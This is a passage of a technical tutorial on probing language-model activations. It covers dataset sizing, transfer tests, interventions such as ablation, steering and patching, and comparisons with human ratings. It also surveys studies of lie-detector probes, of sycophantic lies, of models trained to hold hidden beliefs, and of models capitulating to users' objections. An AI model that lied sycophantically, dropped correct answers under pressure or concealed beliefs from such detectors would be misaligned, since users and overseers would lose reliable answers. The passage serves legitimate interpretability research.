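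The word "reliable" in the title overstates these results. The average gains cover only the five probes with the highest AUC, and someone with three positive examples can't know in advance which five those will be. Averaging over random seeds also hides unlucky draws, which matter most to a user with only one set of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for modern models. They also tested only on emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked directly, which makes the task even easier. The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to spam in text messages.

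The experiments show that extra negatives help on average when positives are scarce. For relatedness, unrelated word pairs are easy to produce by combining words at random. But adding invalid texts to Bogdan's balanced analogies would make some words more common in one class, and a probe could then predict validity from single words again.

### Choosing a method with little data

Another idea is to make the activations easier to learn from by using a sparse autoencoder. This network converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each meant to represent one understandable feature. If one of these features matched the property, a probe might need only a few examples to find it.

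Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, improves results. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks and 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. For each task and size, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and measured its AUC on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with the sparse-autoencoder probes added. Adding the probes brought no average improvement at any size.

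With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, so it could not be used to choose between them. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the sparse-autoencoder probes. If the validation set is one related and one unrelated pair, the AUC is 1 whenever the related pair scores higher, which happens half the time even if the probe is guessing. A researcher with a dozen texts is better off choosing the method in advance.

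### Planning the size of a dataset

*On the data requirements of probing* proposes a way to estimate how many examples a comparison between two probes will need, for instance probes on two different language models:

1. Collect a small pilot dataset, train both probes and note the difference in accuracy.
2. Halve the difference. If each probe's accuracy is within this distance of the best it could reach, the order of the two should not change.
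3. Use a generalisation bound to find the number of training examples that keeps the error this small.
4. Add examples for validation and testing.

A generalisation bound limits how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best classifier of its type. The version used here states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in accuracy is at most

√( 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of training examples and |F| is the number of different classifiers that the probe could become. A linear probe on D dimensions has D + 1 adjustable numbers. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, each can take 2³² values.

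The paper multiplies these figures and gets |F| = 2³² · (D + 1). This is a mistake because every value of one number can occur with every value of the others, so two 32-bit numbers have 2³² · 2³² = 2⁶⁴ combinations, and D + 1 of them have 2^(32(D+1)). The table shows the effect for the paper's example, with D = 4,096 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

| | Paper's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| ln \|F\| | 30.5 | about 90,900 |
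| Bound with 65,536 examples | 0.039 | 1.67 |
| Examples needed for a bound of 0.05 | about 40,000 | about 73 million |

A bound of 1.67 on the difference between two accuracies is uninformative, because that difference can never exceed 1. Bounds of this type must hold even for the least favourable data, so they guarantee little for probes with thousands of weights.

The recommended dataset sizes contain the same mistake. One comparison tested whether the tense of a sentence is easier to read from BERT or from GloVe, which uses fixed word vectors. The recommended size, based on one pilot, was 303,516 training examples. Using the correct count would raise this to more than 100 million, although 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples were enough in the same paper's experiments.

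Those experiments used a power analysis, which does not depend on the bound. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. Both probes classify the same test texts, and McNemar's test looks only at those on which exactly one probe is right. If the first probe alone is right on a texts and the second alone on b, the test statistic is

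(a − b)² / (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 60 texts, a = 14 and b = 4, it is 100/18 = 5.6, so the difference of 17 percentage points is significant.

To estimate the power, the researchers drew many random test sets from a large dataset, ran the test on each, and counted how often it was significant. A normal approximation gives a similar estimate for the small example. If the true proportions are 14/60 and 4/60, a new set of 60 independent texts would give a significant result only about two thirds of the time. Reaching 80 per cent power would take a little over 80 texts. These estimates cover only the test data, and a learning curve is a better guide to whether the probes have enough training data.

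Detecting a small difference takes many texts, because the required number grows roughly with one over the square of the difference. For the same reason, a pilot study is an unreliable basis for planning. In the comparison of BERT with GloVe, pilots of different sizes gave differences between 0.9 and 4.9 percentage points, and the recommended training sets ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples. It is safer to choose the smallest difference that would matter, say ten points, and calculate the power for that.

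## Transfer tests: whether a probe works on new kinds of text

Cross-validation tests a probe on texts outside its training data, but those texts still come from the same dataset. Suppose most related word pairs in a dataset contain two concrete nouns, while most unrelated pairs contain an abstract noun. This difference appears in every fold, so a probe that detects only concreteness will score well. Grouped folds stop a probe from recognising particular items, but they don't remove the difference.

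A transfer test takes a probe trained on one kind of text and applies it unchanged to another, such as a new topic, sentence template, language or corpus. It can reveal that the probe relies on a cue only if the cue's link to the label differs between the two kinds of text. The most informative test data reverse that link, as when Bogdan trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores.

### Language proficiency in nine corpora

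Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knows the language. They used 6,049 essays by learners, from nine corpora in seven languages. The labels were levels on a common European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2, with the top two merged. The activations came from seven embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector), including three sizes of Qwen3. Three of the five kinds of probe were linear and two were small neural networks.

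In one experiment they pooled all the corpora and held out 20 per cent of the essays. In the other they held out one whole corpus at a time. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (mean squared error in levels) / (mean squared error if predictions and true levels were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level.

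| Kappa | Pooled essays | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Linear regression, Qwen3-4B, best layer | 0.672 | 0.404 |
| Logistic regression, Qwen3-8B, best layer | 0.728 | 0.447 |
| Linear regression, E5-Large, best layer | 0.640 | 0.520 |

The text-only baseline used just the essay's length and its average sentence and word lengths. The probes' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

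A probe could gain accuracy on the pooled essays by recognising which corpus an essay came from, because the corpora have different mixes of levels. One English corpus has a single essay below B1, and the Italian corpus has only two above B1. Based on the number of essays at each level, a rule that gave all essays from a corpus the same level (the top level for that English corpus, A2 for the Italian one, and so on) could reach a kappa of about 0.39 on the pooled essays. On a held-out corpus, giving every essay the same level scores a kappa of 0.

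Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also examined the residuals, the differences between predicted and true levels, for Qwen3-4B. On held-out corpora, the predictions spread out almost evenly across the levels. After about layer 25, linear regression often predicted values outside the scale. They conclude that the probes had learned properties of particular corpora, such as topic, language, type of task and rating method. The corpora differ in several of these properties at once, so we can't tell from this analysis which matters most. Two of the corpora are Portuguese, so training on one and testing on the other would at least keep the language fixed.

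Kappa also falls when a probe ranks essays correctly but puts them in the wrong place on the scale. Suppose half the essays in a corpus are at A2 and half at B1, and the probe places every essay one level too high. The ranking is perfect, but the mean squared error is 1, compared with 1.5 for random pairing, so kappa is 0.33. The low scores on held-out corpora may therefore partly reflect a shifted or stretched scale. A rank correlation for each corpus would show how much.

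### From damaged sentences to grammaticality

A probe trained on crude data can also transfer well. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg e-books and damaged each one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. A linear probe on the last token learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged versions.

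The researchers then tested the probe on three English collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. BLiMP has 134,000 sentences in pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA has 10,657 single sentences and SyntaxGym 2,412. The researchers chose the layer and the penalty on held-out damaged sentences, so the choice did not inflate the test scores. They compared the probe with the sentence's probability according to the same model, averaged over tokens on a logarithmic scale. These are the 95 per cent intervals for Llama-3.1-8B:

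| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, share of pairs in the right order | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The probe's lead on BLiMP is larger in AUC than in pairwise accuracy. The two sentences of a pair share nearly all their words, so the effects of length and rare words on probability mostly cancel. AUC also compares sentences from different pairs, where these effects do not cancel.

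The probe trained on English also had a higher AUC than sentence probability in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, though its AUCs were only 0.58 to 0.74. But sentence probability was better at ordering Dutch pairs, with 84 per cent correct against the probe's 77.

The study also included a test on which a grammaticality probe should do badly. "The actor won the award" is more plausible than "The actor won the battle", but both are grammatical. On pairs like this, the probe did worse than sentence probability, which suggests that it detects more than unexpected words.

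Probes trained on BLiMP reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 on the damaged sentences, but probes trained on damaged sentences reached only about 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. Damage is probably easier to detect than the errors in BLiMP, so a transfer score also depends on how hard the new test is.

### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether probes can detect truth. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model, while the same classifier trained on BERT's activations reached 54 per cent. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) then reported that linear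 probes also work and transfer across topics and sentence structures.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with a larger Llama model and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They kept the best of ten probes for each layer and dataset. The table gives the percentage accuracy on scientific facts.

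| Layer (of 60) | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after adding negations to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

They conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general. One candidate is whether the two things a statement mentions are associated. Paris and France are, so this cue would correctly mark "The city of Paris is in France" as true but would also mark "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. All six of Azaria and Mitchell's topics consist mainly of statements without "not", so testing on a new topic could not expose this cue.

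Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the reversal with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements about cities had a nearly perfect AUC on new statements of the same kind but an AUC of about 0 on negated ones, which means they ranked almost all the false negated statements above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

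A model with two directions, which Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, explains the change. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for statements without "not" and −1 for negated ones. Apart from noise, the activation is

h = t·g + t·p·m

The direction g represents truth. The product t·p is 1 whenever the city lies in the country named, so m represents whether the two belong together. Among statements without "not", p is always 1, and the difference of class means points along g + m. If g and m are perpendicular, this probe gives a negated statement the score

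t · (|g|² − |m|²)

The probe therefore labels negated statements the wrong way round if m is longer than g, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and transfers to negated statements if g is longer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. In layer 7, m explained about 38 per cent and g about 10 per cent. In layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, and in the middle layers g explained more than m.

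Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement would cancel m and leave g. Levinstein and Herrmann added only 550 negated statements to more than 16,000 others, which may be why adding them helped so little. But the two-direction model may not fully explain their result. They probed layers near the end of the network, where g should dominate if their language model worked like the one Poulis and colleagues studied, and their classifiers were nonlinear.

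The same kind of reversal occurs with numerical comparisons. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark's probes, when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, were right 7 per cent of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55 per cent in Llama-2-70B. A classifier given only the wording was right 0 per cent of the time. The smaller model's probe probably detected which of the two numbers was larger, whatever the statement said about them.

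### Whether truth directions agree between tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, using seven question-answering datasets on general knowledge, reading, biology and arithmetic. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets had similar directions, with a cosine above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's dataset. Most other pairs had cosines below 0.5 and transferred badly. Training on six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) likewise found no cosine above 0.31 between the probe directions for three benchmarks in five models.

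Low cosines are weak evidence for different directions, because training noise also lowers them. Take two probes that estimate the same direction μ from separate sets of n texts, under the assumptions of the Gaussian example in the section on geometry. Their errors are nearly perpendicular to μ and to each other, so

cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + D/n)

With |μ| = 1 and 3,072 dimensions, the expected cosine between two probes is 0.5 when each is trained on 3,072 texts and 0.02 when each is trained on 60. A researcher should therefore also train two probes on separate halves of the same dataset. If the cosine between those two probes is no higher than the cosine between tasks, the low cosine between tasks is not evidence that the tasks differ.

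Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, so that directions with little variation count less:

(w_A · Σ w_B) / √( (w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B) )

This weighted cosine predicted the AUC of transferred probes almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). The weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, which makes the result less surprising. If probe B was trained on that kind of text and classifies it nearly perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with B's will also classify it well. The weighted cosine measures agreement better than the ordinary cosine, but it requires a working probe for the new task.

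In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer between pairs of datasets does not rule out a shared direction.

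A probe that works on several tasks after being trained on them together doesn't prove that the model has a shared direction. If two tasks have perpendicular directions a and b, a probe with weights a + b can work on both. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven of their datasets did about as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes, as one would expect if the directions were separate. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

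The better test is to train a probe on several tasks and test it on a task left out of training. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed this test with six training tasks, but Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. Both results could be correct. Suppose the direction for each task is the sum of a shared part g and a specific part three times as long, and the specific parts are perpendicular to each other. Averaging the directions over K tasks keeps g and shrinks the specific part by a factor of √K. The specific part that remains is 1.2 times as long as g with six tasks and about half as long as g with 40.

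Some probes fail on new data because "true" means something different there. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements count as lies because they violate that request. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUC of 0.28 on ordinary truth, probably because it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character, which removes the prompt as a cue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes that detected lies requested by a prompt did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

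### Finding out why a transfer failed

A probe may fail on a new kind of text because the model has no representation of the property that is common to the training texts and the new ones, because the probe's direction is a poor estimate of the shared direction, or because the probe's scores on the new texts have shifted relative to the threshold.

A shifted threshold is the easiest to recognise, because it lowers accuracy but not AUC. Suppose a probe's scores average 1 for related pairs and −1 for unrelated ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If a new sentence template adds 2 to every score, accuracy drops from 84 to 58 per cent, while the AUC stays at 0.92. Refitting only the threshold, b, on labelled texts that use the new template but are not in the test set restores accuracy to 84 per cent.

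Refitting only the biases would also test Diera and Scherp's explanation that their probes were less accurate on a new sentence because they were poorly calibrated. If a probe ranks examples poorly, moving its threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. When Azizian and colleagues chose stricter thresholds on their training tasks, the share of wrong answers that the probes accepted on new tasks fell from 34 to 9 per cent, but the share of correct answers they accepted also fell, from 52 to 24 per cent.

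The following order of tests separates the causes as far as possible:

1. **Train a new probe on the new texts and cross-validate it.** If it fails too, the property may not be linearly decodable there, or there may be too few texts. If it succeeds, the failure lies in the transfer. Poulis and colleagues' probes for statements that count cities in a list of two had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, but probes trained on lists of five reached 0.82.
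2. **Calculate the AUC of the old probe on the new texts.** If it is about as high as the new probe's, refit b. If it is clearly below 0.5, look for a cue that the new texts reverse, as negation does.
3. **If the AUC is near 0.5, train on more texts of the original kind.** A rising transfer score suggests that the first probe had estimated the direction badly. A flat score, while accuracy on the original kind keeps rising, suggests that the probe is learning something specific to those texts.
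4. **Train on several other kinds of text, leaving out the new one.** Success is evidence of a shared direction. Failure makes one less likely but can't exclude it, because more varied training data might still reveal it.

A small dataset may leave too few test examples for any of these steps. With the 60 word pairs, a researcher could train the probe on pairs in which one thing is found in the other, such as a church and an organ, and test it on pairs in which one is a type of the other. If this leaves ten related and ten unrelated pairs for testing, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.13 when the probe is guessing. An AUC of 0.7 would then not differ significantly from 0.5, so the researcher would need to collect more test pairs before looking for a cause.

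## Interventions: whether the network uses what a probe reads

A probe can work on every kind of text and still read information that the network ignores. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which is about brain recordings, explains that if a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron further along could read the same information, but the decoder's success doesn't show that any neuron does.

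Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A small nonlinear probe then told past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy on one such network, and 82.9 per cent on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

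In a second experiment, the network's task was to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the "c" was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

### Removing, adding and copying

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activation h at some layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. There are three common ways to do this.

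The first is to remove the probe's direction, which researchers also call ablation. Let u be the probe's weights w, rescaled to length 1. Then

h′ = h − (u · h)u

gives every text the same score, b. For the two-dimensional probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5), with a score of −0.5. If the network relies on this direction, its output should get worse.

The second is to add the direction, which is called steering:

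h′ = h + a·u

The strength a determines how far the activation moves. Lowering the score in the example from 0.5 to −1 requires moving the activation from (2, 1) to (1.25, 1.75). *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, chooses the shift so that the probe reads the value the property would have in a changed situation. If the network uses the direction, its output should change as if the property had changed.

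The third is patching, which copies an activation from one input to another:

1. Run the model on a source text and store the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run the model on a target text up to the layer where the copy will go.
3. Replace the activation there with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and compare the output with the usual one.

Patching copies everything the activation contains, so it shows whether a location matters, not whether a particular direction does.

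### Removing grammar from BERT

Removing one direction often isn't enough, because a new probe may find the property in another direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. This was repeated until a probe did no better than always choosing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicted each word from what remained of the activation. Without any removal, it was right 94 per cent of the time, because the input included the word. As a control, the study removed the same number of random directions.

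| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
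| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage done by removal. This second finding is weaker evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The properties are also hard to compare with each other, because the damage always increased with the number of directions removed. It is fairer to compare each removal with removing the same number of random directions. By that measure, the 45 parts of speech matter most (44 points). Grammatical relations matter much less (5 points), but there the comparison removes 738 random directions, which already destroys nearly everything.

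Whether a network uses a property can also depend on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.3 per cent.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this kind of removal can make an unused property look used, because a probe tends to include properties correlated with its target even when it doesn't need them. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, r for relatedness and f for how common the words are, and the network uses only f. If related pairs lie at (1, 1) and unrelated ones at (−1, −1), r alone separates them perfectly with a margin of 1, but r + f gives a margin of √2, so an SVM learns r + f. Removing that direction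 moves every pair to (0, 0). The network loses f, so its output changes even though it never used r.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers they had trained not to use a property. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other without relying on negation words such as "never". When negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for removal, removing negation step by step eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Removing random directions for comparison is a poor safeguard here, because it rarely affects the correlated property. Balanced data help more, since the classifier did better than guessing when there was no correlation. In an artificial dataset, however, enough rounds of removal destroyed the classifier even without a correlation.

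### Selective units in image networks

Researchers can also remove single units (entries of the activation). Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether the units that are best for probing are also the ones a network needs. For each class of image, such as "bookcase", they sorted the units in every layer of four image networks into 16 equal groups by selectivity (how much more a unit responded to that class than to others) and average activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

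Probes did well both on groups of units that responded strongly to the class and on groups that responded much more strongly to other classes. But removing most of these groups hurt performance little. Removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active caused the largest drops, although other groups also mattered in two of the networks. In AlexNet, removing this group from one layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes are a guide to importance only because the units they pick out partly overlap with those the network depends on.

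The size of an effect also depends on which outcome is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed one unit from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on a single class could fall sharply. A researcher who removes a relatedness direction should therefore test how the model answers questions about relatedness, not just how well it predicts text in general.

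### Probing and steering with the same direction

The best direction for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation contains the property plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The probe w = (1, −1) cancels the noise and reads the property perfectly. But the property affects only the first coordinate, while steering along w also changes the second. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) explains more generally that a feature with a large weight need not carry the signal.

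Sadeghi and Becker measured the difference with a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of class means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that cancels noise, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself. To keep the comparison fair, they read off every direction's steering effect at the strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

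The best probes reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means (Δμ) reached only 0.60 to 0.89. But when steering towards true answers, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Directions between them did better, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched. Across ten depths, three models and both properties, the best steering direction was at least as close to Δμ as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases. So if steering with a probe's weights fails, it is worth trying Δμ before concluding that the network doesn't use the property.

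In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used much smaller samples. They looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the user objects. For each model, they computed the direction from questions on which the model gave in only some of the time. They then removed it from every layer and counted how often the model gave in on other questions.

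| Model | Questions used for the direction | AUC | Change in how often the model gave in (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions beat their shuffled-label thresholds, but only the one with the highest AUC had a clear effect when removed. Beating shuffled labels is therefore not enough to show that the network uses a direction. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters, but three models are too few to establish that, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap so much that their effects may not differ.

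Other comparisons disagree about whether well-separated classes predict good steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that they do across 36 datasets on the behaviour of AI assistants, whereas *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found separation to be a poor predictor. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that steer the model but are not easy to read. However, it tested readability with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations, and a trained probe might have been able to read them.

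In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) used a probe to detect when Llama-3.1-8B was getting a medical question wrong that it usually answered correctly. The probe was 71.6 per cent accurate, compared with 66.7 per cent for always giving the more common label. None of 29 ways of steering improved the model's answers, although the same code could steer refusals. Erasing the signal the probe read lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while random erasures changed almost nothing. Liu attributes this to overlap between the signal and directions that the model needs to answer the questions at all.

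### What a small dataset does to an intervention

A direction estimated from few texts may be too inaccurate for any intervention, even if it classifies well. The table uses the Gaussian example from the section on geometry, with 3,072 dimensions and the difference of class means as the probe. The fourth column shows how far a push of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the activation along μ, the true direction.

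| Distance of each class from the midpoint, \|μ\| | Training texts | Probe accuracy | Movement along μ | Class difference left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55% | 0.14 | 99% |
| 3 | 60 | 88% | 0.39 | 92% |
| 1 | 3,072 | 76% | 0.71 | 71% |
| 3 | 3,072 | over 99% | 0.95 | 32% |

In the second row, the probe is right 88 per cent of the time, but removing its direction leaves 92 per cent of the distance between the classes. The removal would therefore have little effect on a network that relies on the property. Repeated removal doesn't solve this, because probes trained on 60 texts can only find directions that are combinations of those 60 activations. Removing all of these would still leave about 91 per cent of the distance.

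Removing directions can also look far more effective than it is if the researcher tests the removal on the same data used to find the directions. When Liu did this with three directions, the accuracy of a probe for three kinds of error fell from 51.4 to 25.8 per cent. When Liu found the directions in one part of the data and tested their removal on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

Small datasets can work better on real activations than in the Gaussian example, because much of the noise in real activations is confined to a few directions. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered compressed reasoning models that often failed to finish their answers. In one test, steering raised the share of finished answers from 34.2 per cent to between 52.9 and 57.6 per cent, and 50 examples per class worked about as well as the full set. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in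 Language Models* (2025), although directions estimated from 250 examples had the intended effect on average, they moved 29 to 43 per cent of the test samples the wrong way.

Before intervening on a direction estimated from 60 word pairs, a researcher should estimate it separately on two halves of the data. If the two estimates are nearly perpendicular, a failed intervention gives almost no evidence about whether the model uses relatedness.

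### Redundancy and unnatural activations

Removing an accurate direction may still have no effect, because the network has the same information elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had recovered most of the information, perhaps from other words in the sentence. Removing a property from all layers and tokens makes recovery harder, but increases the risk of damaging something else.

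Steering has the opposite problem, because a strong push along a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. The push may create an activation that no text would produce, which makes the later layers behave unpredictably. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that text quality collapsed at high steering strengths.

Comparing the push with one in a random direction that has the same side effects helps to tell the two cases apart. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The models then declined to answer 44, 30 and 18 percentage points more often. Pushes in random directions, with equal side effects on unrelated text, raised these rates by only 7, 9 and 1 points.

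### Repairing failed analogies

Patching avoids part of this problem because the copied activation comes from real text, though it may still be unusual in its new place. Lee and colleagues used patching on four-term analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the right answer is "George Orwell". They kept only analogies for which the model could recall both facts but could not produce the answer without the first pair.

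They first tried to repair failed analogies by replacing the first pair in the text with one that had the same relation and came from an analogy the model had solved. If the model still failed, they copied the activation of the pair's second word, here "Jane Austen", to the word "as".

| Share of failures repaired | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
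| By patching, among the remaining failures | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| By either step | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models often extract the relation from the first pair but fail to pass it on. The patching results fit this explanation but probably overstate the effect. Activations from any layer of "Jane Austen" can be copied to any layer of "as", so a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations, and the table reports the best one. Choosing the combination on half of the failures and testing it on the other half would remove this bias. Copying activations from a pair with a different relation would show how many answers change from the disturbance alone. The first step needs a similar control, such as a new pair from another failed analogy. It also covered only three relations (official language, author and composer).

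These experiments also don't test the probe that the same study trained to tell analogous stories from stories with similar nouns. That probe read individual attention heads in instruction-tuned models, while the patching moved whole activations in other models working on a different kind of analogy. Nobody removed or added the probe's direction. One test would be to remove that direction while the model chooses between the analogous story and the distractor. If the model then chose the distractor more often than after removing a random direction, that would be evidence that it uses what the probe reads. The test would also need story pairs in which noun overlap doesn't predict which story is analogous.

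## Comparing a probe with people and with the model's own answers

Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with that of people, or with the answers the model itself gives. Human data can enter such a study in three ways:

- People supply the labels, as they did for Bogdan's word pairs.
- People's agreement with each other shows how noisy those labels are, and so how high a probe could score.
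- People do the task themselves, and the researcher compares their accuracy with the probe's.

### How noisy ratings limit a probe

Suppose a probe predicts how similar the relations in two stories are, and several people have rated each pair of stories on this. We can write a pair's average rating as

X = T + E

Here T is the average that a very large group of similar people would give, and E is the error from asking only a few of them. The reliability R is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, or var(T)/var(X). It limits the probe's correlation with the ratings:

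1. Let P be the probe's prediction for a pair outside its training data. Which people happened to rate that pair has nothing to do with the probe, so P and E are uncorrelated. P therefore has the same covariance with X as with T.
2. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of T is √R times that of X, so corr(P, X) = √R · corr(P, T).
3. No correlation exceeds 1, so corr(P, X) can't exceed √R.

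Asking more people raises the limit. If the ratings of two individuals have a correlation of r, the average of k people has the reliability

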